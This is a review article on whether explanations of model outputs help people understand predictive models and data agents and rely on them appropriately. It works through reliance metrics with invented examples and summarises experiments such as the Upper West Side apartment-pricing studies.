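# Effects of model explanations on user understanding and calibrated trust in collaborative data analysis

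## Background: models that predict and explain, and people who must judge them

In collaborative data analysis, a person and a computer model work on the same data. The model produces a prediction or other result, often with an explanation, and the person decides what to do with it. In this field, an explanation is anything presented with a model's output that purports to account for it, such as a chart of the most influential inputs, a few comparable cases or a paragraph of prose. Researchers have tested whether explanations help people understand how a model reached its output, and whether they help people follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. These are separate questions because a person can understand a model well and still accept its mistakes.

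### Scoring a table, running an analysis

In the older form of this work, software fits a predictive model to a table of past cases with known outcomes. Each row is one case (a patient, a loan applicant, a house) and each column is one variable, such as age or income. The model then predicts a number or a category for each new case, and a doctor, loan officer or valuer reads that output and makes the decision. People and algorithms can also work together earlier, when preparing the data. *Visual Analytics for Explainable and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Chatzimparmpas, 2025) describes dashboards for doing this. One dashboard, HardVis, suggests which training cases to remove or multiply when some categories are rare, and the analyst inspects the suggestions on several linked charts before confirming them.

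In the newer form, a person asks a language model a question in ordinary language, and the model finds the relevant files, writes code, runs it and reports a result. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Agents*, call such systems data agents and rank them from 0 to 5, on a scale borrowed from self-driving cars. At level 1 the model answers single queries and the person does everything else. At level 2 the agent carries out procedures inside a pipeline designed by a person. At level 3 the agent arranges the pipeline and the person supervises, and at levels 4 and 5 nobody supervises. Explanations matter most up to level 3, where a person still has to accept or reject the result. That person may have to judge almost any sort of work. Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Data Science Agents*, mapped 45 systems onto six stages of data science, from acquiring the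 data to monitoring a finished model.

A predictive model's mistake is a wrong number for one case, whereas an agent can go wrong at any step and still produce a tidy table. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) audited DS-STAR, an agent that already checks its own plans as it works, on 1,054 benchmark tasks. It scored zero on 580, and in 405 of those it gave a normal-looking wrong answer with no sign of failure. In one task, the agent had to set two top-five rankings side by side. It joined them without a rule for matching rows, which paired every entry in one list with every entry in the other and produced a well-formed table of 25 rows. In another, a join ran without an error message but dropped a year of data. The agent ran on a single language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the rate may well differ in other setups, but the kind of error is familiar to anyone who has merged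 spreadsheets. The person checking such work has to judge a series of choices about which files to use, which rows to keep and how to define each quantity.

### One prediction, explained four ways

A small invented example shows what explanations can look like. A valuer uses a model that predicts house prices from floor area and age. It is an additive model, which means that its prediction is a sum of separate contributions, one per input. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) gives the general form:

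*f*(*x*) = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*_D(*x*_D)

Here β₀ is a base value and each *f* is a "shape function", a curve that turns one input into its contribution. In the invented model, the base is 300,000. Floor area adds nothing at 80 square metres and 2,000 for every square metre beyond that. Age subtracts nothing for the first 20 years and 1,000 for each later year. The model therefore predicts 300,000 + 80,000 − 20,000 = 360,000 for a 40-year-old house of 120 square metres.

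| Kind of explanation | What the valuer sees beside "360,000" |
|---|---|
| Contributions | Base 300,000; size +80,000; age −20,000 |
| Similar past sales | 118 m², 38 years old, sold for 352,000; 125 m², 43 years old, sold for 371,000 |
| Counterfactual | At 110 m² instead of 120 m², the prediction would have been 340,000 |
| Written rationale | "The house is larger than most nearby, which raises its value, though its age takes something off." |

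The list of contributions is a feature attribution, which scores each input's part in one prediction. The valuer can use it to check the weight of each factor against experience. Past sales, by contrast, are evidence about the market as much as about the model, and they do not show how the model combined size with age. Similar examples can also help explain an image classifier's predictions. *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* describes an experimental mushroom-identification app that displayed, for each species the model proposed, the known example closest to the user's photograph in the model's internal representation. The user could then compare the two by eye.

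A counterfactual shows the model's output for one changed version of the input. The written rationale is the easiest explanation to read but the least closely tied to the model's calculation. A language model could have written it from the listing and the price alone, without access to that calculation. It could just as easily have added "and the street is quiet", although the pricing model has no input for streets.

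A data agent usually produces code, intermediate tables and a closing summary in prose. It may also produce a reasoning trace, which is the text the language model writes before its answer.

### Models that people can read, and explanations added afterwards

In the house example, the contributions are the calculation itself, so anyone with the two curves on paper can reproduce the 360,000. An additive model's structure makes it readable in this way, and *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) points out that plotting every curve shows the entire model.

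Most large neural networks and big ensembles of decision trees are opaque because they combine their inputs in too many interacting steps for a person to follow. A separate method has to produce the explanation afterwards. One common method, SHAP, measures how much the prediction changes, on average, when an input is added to different combinations of the other inputs. Another, LIME, fits a simple model to the opaque model's outputs for inputs close to the case being explained.

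Explanations simplify the model, because one that reproduced it exactly everywhere would be as hard to read as the model itself. They can therefore lack faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what actually produced the output. Suppose an opaque model predicts 300,000 for every house except those that are both large and new, which it prices at 400,000. For a large new house compared with a small old one, SHAP divides the extra 100,000 equally, giving 50,000 to size and 50,000 to newness. This split is correct by SHAP's definition, but a valuer who takes "size +50,000" at face value will expect the model to price a large *old* house at 350,000, when it actually predicts 300,000. LIME can also be unfaithful when its simple model fits the opaque model poorly near the case being explained. Prose rationales are even less constrained, since nothing forces the text to match the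 computation.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people in fields such as criminal justice and healthcare should build interpretable models instead of trying to explain black boxes. Interpretable models can be less accurate, however. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly on small datasets, but are less competitive when the outcome depends on many inputs acting in combination. Adding terms for pairs of inputs recovers some of the lost accuracy but makes the model harder to read, because each pair needs a contour map instead of a curve. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that the maps that popular methods learn are so irregular that practitioners cannot meaningfully interpret them or check them against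 domain knowledge. Koike therefore restricts every map to a single smooth hill. On six benchmark datasets, the restricted models matched standard additive models in accuracy and came close to the unrestricted pairwise ones.

*Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (2024) notes that even single curves range from smooth lines to staircases, depending on how the developer built the model, and that some are harder to read than others. "Readable by construction" therefore describes a model's form, and it takes an experiment to find out whether a given person can read the model.

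The same divide appears in the output of data agents. The code that ran is an exact record of what produced the result but may be pages long, while the prose summary is short and may leave out the join that went wrong. Yan and colleagues tried to make the exact record more useful with RADAR, a system that logs the inputs, row counts and column values at each step and blocks certain suspect operations, including the unmatched join of the two rankings. Silent errors fell from 405 to 289 on the same tasks. Software did the checking, with no human reader involved, so the gain was in the agent's own work.

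### When the person sees the answer

Experiments on explanations also differ in what they show and when. In a prediction-only design, the valuer sees the house and the model's prediction of 360,000. In a prediction-and-explanation design, the contributions or past sales appear with the prediction. In a third design, the valuer first commits to a figure, say 330,000, then sees the model's output and may revise. In a staged-reveal design, the output appears after a delay or when the valuer asks for it.

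Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared most of these designs. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. Some worked with no AI. Others saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and some of these participants were also told when the AI's confidence was low. The remaining groups had to click to see the suggestion, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image. The researchers called these last three designs cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt the quick acceptance of an answer and give the person a chance to think.

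It matters whether people see a model's recommendation before or after giving their own answer, because a figure seen early tends to anchor later judgement. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports from earlier work that people who see the recommendation first decide faster and feel more confident, while those who answer first accept fewer wrong recommendations. It also explores "evaluative AI", in which the system offers evidence about the possible answers without recommending one.

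Existing research favors designs that show the AI's answer first. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025) reviews 105 articles on AI-assisted decisions and finds 131 distinct sequences of interaction. The AI's answer came first in 67 of them, and the person answered before seeing it in 28. In 81% of the AI-first sequences, the answer came with supporting information, such as an explanation or a confidence value. More than half of the decision tasks used non-experts. The review's search ended in June 2023, early in the development of data agents. Having the person answer first is an awkward fit for these agents, because people delegate an analysis to avoid doing it themselves.

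### Trust, reliance and calibration

The terms for judging how people use such systems predate modern AI and come from research on autopilots, alarms and industrial controllers. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, meaning overreliance on it, from disuse, meaning neglect or underuse of automation that would have helped. They attributed disuse largely to false alarms.

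Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, described cases of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is what the person does with the agent's output. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to engage it, or may distrust it but use it anyway because they lack confidence in their own skill. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor measure of reliance.

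In their account, trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability and can lead to misuse, while distrust falls short of it and can lead to disuse. They added two refinements that are important for data analysis. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity is how closely that trust follows a particular function or moment.

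Studies of AI advice apply the same idea to single decisions. Overreliance is accepting wrong output, underreliance is rejecting correct output, and calibrated reliance is following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Calibrated reliance requires more than an accurate general opinion of the model. Suppose the house-price model is within an acceptable margin on eight houses out of ten. A valuer who knows this and accepts eight of the ten predictions may still have accepted both of the bad ones.

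### The hope behind explanations

A valuer can learn from a model's track record that two predictions in ten will be bad, but not which ones. Explanations are supposed to help identify them. Lee and See had already advised designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust, and to simplify a system's algorithms or show its intermediate results in a form that operators could follow. They also said that a simpler, less capable system might sometimes be better than a more capable one that nobody could understand.

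Suppose somebody mistyped the floor area of the house, which is really 80 square metres. A valuer who sees only "360,000" may think the price a little high and let it pass. A valuer who has walked through the rooms and sees "size +80,000" has a specific reason to object, and can work out that the correct entry would have given 280,000. A leaking roof is harder to catch because the model has no column for roofs, so both contributions look right even though the price is too high.

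The hope also depends on the valuer reading the contributions for every house. Buçinca and colleagues doubted that people do this, because checking each explanation takes effort. They suggested that people instead form a general impression of the AI's competence, and that the mere presence of an explanation improves that impression.

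## What an explanation can add in theory, and how its effects are measured

Designers hope explanations will help users spot a model's bad predictions, but an explanation may simply make users follow the model more often. An experiment has to distinguish these two effects, and the most obvious measure, how often users agree with the model, cannot do so.

### Why agreement is a poor measure

Suppose an analyst and an AI both answer 100 yes/no questions, such as whether a given customer will cancel a subscription. The analyst answers first, then sees the AI's answer with an explanation and may switch. Both are right in 45 cases, only the AI in 25, only the analyst in 15, and neither in 15, so the AI alone scores 70% and the analyst alone 60%. Because each question has only two possible answers, they disagree only in the 40 cases where exactly one of them is right. Assume that the analyst never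 switches when the two agree.

The table compares the results with two different explanations, A and B.

| Who is right at first | Cases | Analyst right at the end, with A | Analyst right at the end, with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Only the AI | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| Only the analyst | 15 | 5 | 12 |
| Neither | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 72 |

With A, the analyst switches to the AI's answer in 20 of the 25 cases where only the AI is right, but also in 10 of the 15 where only the analyst is. They gave the same answer in another 60 cases from the start, so they end up agreeing 90% of the time. With B, the analyst switches less and agreement is 78%. A therefore scores higher on agreement but lower on accuracy, at 70% compared with 72% for B. The analyst could also have reached 70% by copying the AI every time. An analyst who could always tell who was right would score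 85%.

Each time the analyst overrules the AI, the final score gains one point relative to the AI's own score if the AI was wrong, and loses one if it was right. The analyst gains five points and loses five with A, and gains 12 and loses 10 with B. The agreement rate depends only on how many times the analyst overruled the AI.

Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, showed that people can agree with an AI equally often but differ widely in accuracy. In their lending experiment, the AI's recommendations were correct for 8 of 12 loan applications. A participant who followed eight recommendations might have accepted all the correct ones and rejected all the wrong ones, scoring 100%. Another might have accepted the four wrong ones and only four of the correct ones, scoring 33.3%. Both would have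 agreed with the AI 66.7% of the time.

Scores that combine people's responses to good and bad advice can mislead too. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave its advice in separate parts. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. If advice is right more often than wrong, an explanation that makes people follow good and bad advice more often by the same amount will still raise a combined score.

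### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed two separate rates, both calculated only from cases where the person's first answer and the AI's advice differ and one of them is right.

Relative AI reliance = switches from a wrong first answer to correct advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice

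Relative self-reliance = correct first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice

In the example, relative AI reliance is 20/25 = 0.80 with A and 15/25 = 0.60 with B. Relative self-reliance is 5/15 = 0.33 with A and 12/15 = 0.80 with B. An explanation that only makes the AI more persuasive will raise relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance. If people are judging the advice better, one rate should rise without a matching fall in the other.

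Which explanation is better also depends on the mix of cases. With B, the analyst loses five more of the AI's correct answers than with A, but keeps seven more of their own. If the analyst alone had been right in only five cases, B would preserve only about two more of the analyst's correct answers, and A would come out ahead. According to Schemmer and colleagues, the analyst outperforms the AI alone when relative self-reliance times the number of cases only the analyst got right exceeds (1 − relative AI reliance) times the number only the AI got right. With A, both products are 5, so the analyst only matches the AI. With B, they are 12 and 10, so the analyst does better than the AI.

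Both rates require an unaided first answer. Many researchers have instead counted every accepted error as overreliance. By that count, the analyst using A over-relies on the AI in 25 of the 30 cases where it is wrong, or 83%. But in 15 of those 25 cases, the analyst had made the same mistake before seeing the AI's answer. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) lists all eight combinations of right and wrong across first answer, advice and final answer, and shows how three approaches to measurement label them. When the first answer, advice and final answer are all wrong, the traditional label is overreliance. The rates of Schemmer and colleagues exclude this case. A third approach, which estimates how far the technology dominates the person, labels it "detrimental reliance".

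Asking participants for a first answer also changes the task. Buçinca and colleagues used it to make people think harder, so a researcher who adds it to measure overreliance may also reduce it. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that participants may have become anchored to their first answers. They suggest estimating those answers from people who did the task without AI, though that would also be an approximation.

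### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way toward the advice. Researchers then use the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

If a valuer first puts a house at 330,000, sees a model's prediction of 360,000 and settles on 350,000, the estimate has moved 20,000 towards a prediction that was 30,000 away. The weight of advice is therefore 20,000/30,000 = 0.67. A valuer who ignores the model scores 0, and one who adopts its figure scores 1. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the prediction, because the denominator is then zero.

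Weight of advice, like agreement, measures how much advice influences people, whether or not it makes them more accurate. Suppose a valuer raises an estimate from 330,000 to 350,000 after seeing a model's advice. If the house is worth 355,000, the error shrinks from 25,000 to 5,000. If the advice was too high because somebody mistyped the floor area, and the house is worth 280,000, the same change increases the error from 50,000 to 70,000. To measure calibrated reliance, a researcher has to compare the weight people give to good advice with the weight they give to bad advice.

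### Following too often, or following in the wrong cases

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to grading reliance by how each case turned out. Suppose two loan applicants have identical records and the AI makes the same recommendation for both, but one repays and the other defaults. Grading by outcome would count accepting the AI's advice as appropriate for one applicant and inappropriate for the other, although the lender had no way to tell them apart. Fok and Weld prefer "strategy-graded" reliance, which counts accepting the advice as appropriate when people can expect the AI to do better than they would.

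They also point out that perfect reliance does not guarantee good results. In their example, two people sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Its explanations let both people recognise when it is right, so both rely on it perfectly. With the AI, the person who is 80% accurate alone reaches 82%, and the person who is 50% accurate alone reaches 55%.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turned the strategy-graded idea into a calculation. They treat the final decision as a choice between two recommendations, the person's own and the AI's, and compare the real person with an ideal one who draws the best possible conclusions from the available information. Applied to the 100 cases, with one point per correct answer and the assumption that the details of each case reveal who is right, the calculation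 has five steps:

1. Find the baseline, which is the best score from always following the same party. Here that is the AI's 70.
2. Find the rational benchmark, which is the best score from choosing case by case. Here it is 85. The gap of 15 points is the most that combining the two can add.
3. Find the reliance level, which is the share of disagreements in which the person sides with the AI. The ideal is 25/40, or 62.5%. With A the analyst is at 30/40 (75%) and relies too much, and with B at 18/40 (45%) and relies too little.
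4. Find the best possible score at the person's actual reliance level. With A, an ideal chooser who has to side with the AI 30 times would take all 25 of its correct answers and five wrong ones, for a score of 80. With B, an ideal chooser who sides with it only 18 times would miss seven of its correct answers, for a score of 78.
5. Split the shortfall. The drop from the benchmark to the step 4 score is the reliance loss, and the drop from there to the actual score is the discrimination loss. Both are fractions of the 15-point gap.

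| | With A | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Rational benchmark | 85 | 85 |
| Best score at the analyst's reliance level | 80 | 78 |
| Actual score | 70 | 72 |
| Reliance loss | 5/15 = 0.33 | 7/15 = 0.47 |
| Discrimination loss | 10/15 = 0.67 | 6/15 = 0.40 |

With A, most of the shortfall comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. The analyst could gain 10 points without changing how often they follow it. With B, the analyst chooses the cases better but follows the AI too rarely, which causes the larger loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that an analyst who follows the AI too often or too rarely may need to know how accurate it is, while one who follows it in the wrong cases needs help seeing where it tends to succeed and fail. They acknowledge that a change aimed at one loss will probably affect the other.

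The figure of 85 depends on the generous assumption that the case details reveal who is right. If they gave no clue, the best strategy would be to copy the AI every time, so the benchmark would fall to 70 and the person would have nothing to add. With real data, the benchmark lies somewhere between these figures, and it is hard to estimate because each case may be unique. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper estimate, which treats every observed outcome as knowable in advance, and a lower one, which groups similar cases and picks the person or the AI, whichever does better, for each group.

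Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and the AI was so much better than they were that the benchmark was barely above the baseline. Guo and colleagues concluded that this experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI can do better together. In the second, on predicting whether defendants would be rearrested, people who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. In the third, on law-school admission questions, nearly all the loss was discrimination loss.

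The framework does not cover a valuer who settles on a figure between the two recommendations. Discrimination loss can also have two causes, since a person may misjudge either the AI's chances of being right or their own.

### What is left for an explanation to do

Guo and colleagues note that an explanation of the AI's output would not change what their ideal decision-maker does. This decision-maker already has the case details and the recommendation, and knows how both relate to the truth. A feature attribution repackages this information and loses some of it.

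Real analysts lack that knowledge and have limited time and attention. In theory, an explanation like this helps by making up for those limits, for instance by directing the analyst to a suspicious input. Comparable house sales or a passage from a source document can do more, because they may add evidence the analyst did not have. Two theories published in 2023 are meant to predict when explanations will help in practice, and both focus on checking.

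### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice. A person can do the task alone, check the AI's answer or accept it unchecked. People weigh the effort of each option against its likely benefit, often unconsciously. An explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking attractive enough to compete with accepting the answer unchecked.

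Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that the AI is wrong in two cases out of ten and a correct answer is worth €10 to the analyst. If checking always catches and fixes the error, checking is worth 0.2 × €10 = €2 per case on average. An analyst who would pay €5 to avoid the effort of checking will accept every answer unchecked. An explanation that cuts this cost to €3 won't change that decision, but one that cuts it to €1 makes checking worthwhile.

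This could be why many explanations have had no effect on overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that in earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. For example, participants answering questions about a text had to read an explanation about as demanding as the text itself.

The theory predicts that explanations will reduce overreliance more on hard tasks, where working alone takes a lot of effort, and when the explanations are easier to follow. Higher rewards for correct answers should also reduce overreliance. People should value explanations more when the task is hard or the explanation is easy to use. If overreliance stayed the same when researchers raised the reward or made checking much quicker, that would count against the theory. The team's five maze experiments largely supported the predictions, although the expected drop in overreliance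 did not appear for medium-sized mazes.

The effort a person spends using an explanation can't be observed directly, which makes the theory hard to disprove. Whenever an explanation fails, a defender can say that it took too much effort to use. A fair test has to vary that effort deliberately or measure it separately.

Explanations can change behaviour even when they contain nothing to check, which is harder for the theory to explain. Jakubik and colleagues cite Lai and Tan's result that people followed an AI more often when it came with explanations, even if the content was random. Random highlighting does not make checking easier, so the result fits better with Buçinca and colleagues' suggestion that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to keep trust out of their experiments, for instance by giving no information about the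 AI's accuracy, so their results provide little evidence about how much effort matters compared with trust.

### Answers that people can verify

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. They define success as synergy, meaning that the person and the AI together perform better than either does alone.

Their main example is a maze. If an AI highlights a route out, a person can check it much faster than they could find one. Many problems in computer science are like this, with solutions that are slow to find but quick to check. The format of the explanation matters less than the task. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to confirm where Albert Einstein was born, but highlighted praise in a film review is not enough to confirm that the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call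 the film terrible.

According to Fok and Weld, whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning matters little for a single decision. An explanation can misdescribe how the AI reached its answer and still let the person confirm that the answer is right, while a faithful list of the model's weights may not help them check it at all. If Fok and Weld are right, replacing a black box with a readable model, as Rudin recommends, would not by itself improve single decisions. They accept, however, that faithful explanations may help people debug a model or learn its limits.

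They give two reasons why feature attributions rarely expose errors in a useful way. The AI may be wrong for a plausible reason, so the person notices no error, or right for a bad reason, which may lead the person to reject a correct answer. Forecasts add a further problem because nobody can verify today whether a borrower will default next year.

Verification may also be able to show that something is wrong but not that it is right. A route that crosses a wall is wrong, but another route may still exist. In data analysis, a reader who sees that an agent combined two five-row lists into 25 rows can tell at once that something went wrong. Ten rows would look fine but could still contain wrong figures.

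To support their claim, Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from earlier studies. The explanation allowed verification in five of them, and all five showed synergy. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three the AI's answers and confidence scores produced synergy without any explanation. The pattern is clear, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, when the results were already known. The test would be stronger if independent raters classified the explanations before seeing any results.

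Fok and Weld also propose an experiment in which a person has to say which of a maze's three exits is closest. They predict that showing the route to the AI's chosen exit will not produce synergy, because the person would still have to work out the routes to the other two, but that showing the shortest routes to all three exits should. The opposite pattern would be strong evidence against the theory, as would any explanation that produced synergy without making the answer easier to check.

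The experiment by Schemmer and colleagues is a less clear-cut test. They asked 199 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with AI advice either alone or with the most influential words highlighted. People cannot use highlighted words to verify that a review is fake. Even so, relative AI reliance rose from 30% to 39%, while relative self-reliance fell from 72% to 69%, a change that could be due to chance. People seemed to accept more good advice without accepting much more bad advice, which is hard to explain by verification. But the rise in AI reliance was only borderline significant (p = 0.05), and people with the AI's help did not do significantly better than people alone, so there was no synergy. Schemmer and colleagues suggest that the highlights may have taught participants something about the task, but learning is largely outside the scope of both theories.

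The two theories differ most over rewards. Vasconcelos and colleagues expect people to put in more effort when a correct answer is worth more. On Fok and Weld's account, extra effort helps little if people cannot check the answer. Researchers could test this by giving people only feature attributions and paying them more to catch wrong loan forecasts. If people caught more errors with the higher pay, being able to check the answer would look less essential.

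### How studies measure reliance

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that used behavioural measures of appropriate reliance. Ten took the traditional approach of counting how often people accepted wrong advice and rejected correct advice, ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used the dominance approach. The table shows how many studies used each of eight common measures and what result each would give for explanations A and B. The two relative rates use the definitions given above, and the other measures use the review's definitions.

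| Measure | Studies | With A | With B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 | 70% | 72% |
| Overreliance | 13 | 25% | 7.5% |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 | 80% | 60% |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 | 33% | 80% |
| Underreliance | 8 | 12.5% | 25% |
| Agreement with the AI | 8 | 90% | 78% |
| Switching to the AI after disagreement | 8 | 75% | 45% |
| Accuracy after disagreement | 5 | 62.5% | 67.5% |

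If more agreement and more switching count as success, A does better on four of these measures and B on four. Two studies could also report very different levels of overreliance for identical behaviour if they define it differently. The review defines overreliance as the share of all disagreements in which the AI led people to change a correct first answer to a wrong one, which gives 10/40 = 25% for A. Dividing the same 10 errors by the 15 cases in which only the analyst was right gives 67%, and the traditional count gives 83%.

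The studies also have some limits. Participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies, and seven studies used a simulated AI. Nearly all the tasks had a fixed set of answers, one of them correct. Raees and Papangelis say that researchers have barely explored how to measure reliance on generated material, which often has no single right answer. A data agent's report, for example, may contain a dozen choices, some sound and some not, and the user usually has no initial answer of their own to compare it with.

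Many researchers also ask participants how much they trust the AI, but the answers predict behaviour only weakly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a trust questionnaire correlated at 0.425 with how often people followed the AI's advice, accounting for about 18% of the variation. In the hotel-review experiment, average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without explanations and 4.40 with them, even though relative AI reliance rose by nine points.

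Even a questionnaire that perfectly predicted how often people follow the AI would not measure calibrated reliance. Schemmer and colleagues found that participants who trusted the AI more accepted more of its good advice (higher relative AI reliance) but also more of its bad advice (lower relative self-reliance).

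## Experiments on understanding: can people predict what the model will do?

People who say they understand a model may be mistaken, so researchers also test them. In a common test, people predict the model's output for a case they have not seen. Explanations often improve these predictions, but they have helped people much less in noticing when the model is wrong.

### Ways of testing understanding

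In a simulation task, a person looks at a case and predicts what the model will output. The prediction is correct if it matches the model's output, even if the model is wrong. As *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) explains, Hase and Bansal distinguished two forms in 2020. In forward simulation, the person gets an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person first sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts what the model would do if the input changed.

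Researchers also ask people to name the most important inputs, answer what-if questions and spot errors. The invented house-price model from earlier shows how these tests differ. It starts at 300,000, adds 2,000 for each square metre above 80 and subtracts 1,000 for each year of age above 20.

| Test | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | What will the model predict for a 30-year-old house of 100 m²? | 330,000 |
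| Important inputs | What moved the prediction most for the 40-year-old house of 120 m²? | Size (+80,000, against −20,000 for age) |
| What-if | What would the model predict if that house were 10 years old? | 380,000 |
| Error detection | Is 360,000 a fair price for that house? | It depends on the house |

Anyone who has the model's two curves can work out the first three answers. The last one also takes some knowledge of houses.

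A person can get a high simulation score without understanding the model. Suppose a model answers 90 out of 100 yes/no questions correctly. A person who knows all 100 answers, and assumes that the model does too, will correctly predict 90 of its outputs. Researchers therefore need to compare people who saw an explanation with people who did not.

### House prices with visible and hidden coefficients

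Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people, whom they recruited online. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model, the simplest kind of additive model, which multiplies each input by a fixed number called a coefficient. One version used two inputs:

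price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The other version added six inputs, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. On ordinary apartments, the two versions made the same predictions when rounded to the nearest $100,000, so any difference in how people behaved came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 participants were randomly assigned to five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two or eight inputs, with its coefficients either visible or hidden, and the fifth had no model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. Participants practiced on ten apartments, learning their real sale prices, and then moved on to twelve new ones. The groups with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the sale price.

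People who saw the two coefficients guessed the model's predictions most accurately. Those who saw all eight did worst, even worse than people who saw none.

Understanding the simple model better did not lead people to use it better. People who saw its two coefficients said they were slightly more confident in the model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but on the ten ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people with the hidden eight-input version. Following the model more closely would have helped, because its predictions were more accurate on average than people's final estimates. Those estimates were still better than the ones people made without a model.

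In the second experiment, with 750 new participants, the researchers divided the prices by ten in case New York prices had confused people. The main results were the same, though the difference in confidence was no longer significant. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned that there was a model, which let the researchers measure weight of advice. Again, there was no significant difference between the simple visible model and the complex hidden one. Telling people that the hidden model's predictions came from a human expert made no measurable difference either.

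### Why people missed large mistakes

The last two apartments in the first experiment had odd layouts. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so for a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the two-input version predicts $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000. The researchers had invented this apartment, so it had no true price, but people without a model gave lower estimates than people with one. Among people with a model, those who saw the coefficients gave estimates closer to the inflated prediction.

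The other apartment was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-input model predicted $1,190,000. People with a model made worse estimates than people without one, and those who saw the coefficients made worse estimates than those who did not.

The table shows what happened with the three-bathroom apartments across the four experiments.

| Experiment | People | What was different | Did people correct the model less when they saw its coefficients? |
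|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original design | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before meeting the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | No guessing of the model's prediction; some people got a warning about odd layouts | Yes without the warning; no significant difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations, the first of which is anchoring. In the first two experiments, people could still see their guess of the model's prediction while they estimated the price. Those who knew the two coefficients had guessed high because they knew what the model would do. Those who did not know them had wrongly assumed that the model would adjust for the odd layout, so they had guessed lower and had a more sensible number on the screen.

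The second explanation is information overload, in which the coefficients distract people from the apartment. The fourth experiment tested this. It dropped the guessing step, which removed the first source of anchoring, and the effect remained. Some participants also saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They moved further from the model's inflated predictions, and seeing the coefficients no longer made a significant difference. For a second invented apartment, with three bathrooms in only 350 square feet, a gap in the same direction may have remained (p = 0.10).

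It would be surprising if a formula with two coefficients overloaded people. The visible arithmetic may instead have made the high price look justified, and a message telling people to consider the layout would counteract that too. The experiments provide stronger evidence that the effect exists, and that a warning reduces it, than they do for any particular cause.

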